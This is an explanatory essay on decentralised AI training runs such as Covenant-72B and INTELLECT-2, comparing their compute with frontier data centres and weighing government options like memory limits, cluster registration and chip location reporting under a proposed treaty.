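Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much computing as training Covenant-72B. The difference in speed between Covenant AI's network and the largest data centres is even larger. The amount of text each Covenant peer processed per round implies that twenty peers together performed about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres at the end of 2025 could each perform about 3 × 10²⁰, roughly 3,500 times as many. Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed is ten times the figure calculated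 here, but even at that speed the network would be 300 times slower than one such data centre.

These models vary in quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, Covenant-72B answered 67% correctly, about the same as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. INTELLECT-1 got 33%, and the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested got 24%, no better than guessing. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned in 2026.

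Other companies claim larger models. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained one with 107 billion weights in July 2025, working with China Mobile, and promised to publish the weights of a retrained version. 0G claims less on its own blog, where it calls its work a training framework and Covenant-72B a working model that anyone can download. Macrocosmos, another start-up, trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of a single site, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. But training a large model on little text takes relatively little computing. Even at 40% of their rated speed, 48 A100s would need about two and a half years to do as much computing as Covenant-72B took.

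Decentralised training may better suit a later stage of training, in which developers now let a model attempt many problems and reward the successful attempts. Generating attempts takes most of the chip time, and a machine can do it alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

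### What limits training on scattered machines

Memory limits who can take part. In DiLoCo and its successors, every participant has to hold the whole model and the extra data that training requires, so the model can be no larger than the participant with the least memory can hold, as Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out. Covenant AI let anyone join, but few people could afford the eight B200s it required of each peer as a minimum, which cost about $50 an hour. Every one of these peers would have had to register under MIRI's treaty, because eight B200s have slightly more computing power than sixteen H100s, the treaty's threshold.

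Developers can get around the memory limit by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machines then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, which puts more strain on slow connections. This strain is relatively smaller in larger models, because widening a model increases the computing faster than the communication. Pluralis has also found a way to make the messages up to 100 times smaller. In June 2026 it ran a training project for a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of different graphics chips, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of training outside data centres. The model is still very small by frontier standards.

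Participants may also drop out, make mistakes or cheat. In the Covenant run, a program called a validator checked whether peers' summaries improved the model on small samples of text, and looked for peers who had copied others. At least 70 peers took part at some point. On average, about 24 were active and the run used the work of 17. These checks worked well enough, and Epoch AI does not think unreliable participants or slow connections will stop larger runs.

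But open recruitment makes a run easy to notice. Covenant AI found and paid its participants through a public blockchain, and they exchanged summaries through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with Cloudflare or the operator of the validator. Kryś and colleagues worry about future networks with no central point, which nobody could switch off. They wrote that no training system had become fully decentralised as of 2025.

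The number of chips is the tightest limit on training outside large data centres. Low-communication training lets the chips be spread across many sites, but it needs at least as many of them and may need more. Training a model like Grok 4 in a year would take about 40,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed. Spreading the work over 10,000 sites would raise that to 240,000, given the sixfold loss of efficiency implied by Epoch AI's trend. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $1 billion in the first case and $7 billion in the second.

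The computing power used in decentralised training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, and compares AI training with two other projects that pooled many people's machines. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. At the speed it reached, it would perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues caution that such a network would be less efficient at training AI. Bitcoin's participants own about $30 billion of equipment, which is useless for AI, but the same money would buy enough chips for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

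A decentralised network with as much funding as Bitcoin could train a model with six times as much compute as Grok 4 took. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they would pass that in little more than a year, and the network would be behind again. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training will probably not catch up with the frontier this decade.

A state that only wants to stay ahead therefore has little to fear from training outside large data centres. A treaty that sets a fixed limit has a much smaller margin. Training Covenant-72B already took about half of the 10²⁴ operations above which MIRI's treaty would ban training, and as algorithms improve, a run of that size will produce a more capable model each year. For such a treaty, the number of chips outside monitored sites also matters more than their share of the world total. The 240,000 chips in the example above would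 be only 1.5% of the world's roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

### What governments could do, and at what cost

Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. This works because participants need expensive hardware for its memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a different approach in a 2023 American order, since revoked, which required providers to report clusters defined partly by a networking speed of at least 100 gigabits a second. That definition makes sense only if serious training needs fast links, which is becoming less true. But people also need memory to run models. If a memory limit were too low for the largest open models, anyone running one privately would have to register, even if they never trained anything. A memory limit would also be less effective against training methods that split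 the model between machines.

If a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the size at which clusters have to register. The treaty's threshold of sixteen H100s mainly affects companies and well-funded laboratories. At a threshold of two, owners would have to register equipment worth about $60,000, and inspectors would deal with many more small firms, university departments and hospitals. Barnett acknowledges that each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

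He also considers asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests scattered training. That would mean monitoring people who had done nothing wrong, and he thinks a competent opponent might defeat it. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends helping whistleblowers, tracking chips and examining financial records, as well as limits on clusters. These methods depend less on detecting training from data traffic, because a project with thousands of chips needs suppliers, money and staff wherever the chips are.

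The MIRI treaty would also ban research that advances distributed training. It would be hard to write this ban narrowly, because Google developed its latest method largely to keep very large clusters working when chips fail. The ban would also end work that some people value. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training could keep a few companies from controlling all advanced AI, and could let hospitals or car owners contribute private data without handing it over.

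Governments can act more easily before the chips spread. Barnett wants to keep most chips in large data centres by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing power instead. They would then depend on the big cloud companies, which could raise prices, refuse customers or see how much computing each one used. Barnett would also require that new chips work only if they report their location, but this would not affect the millions of chips that companies have already installed.
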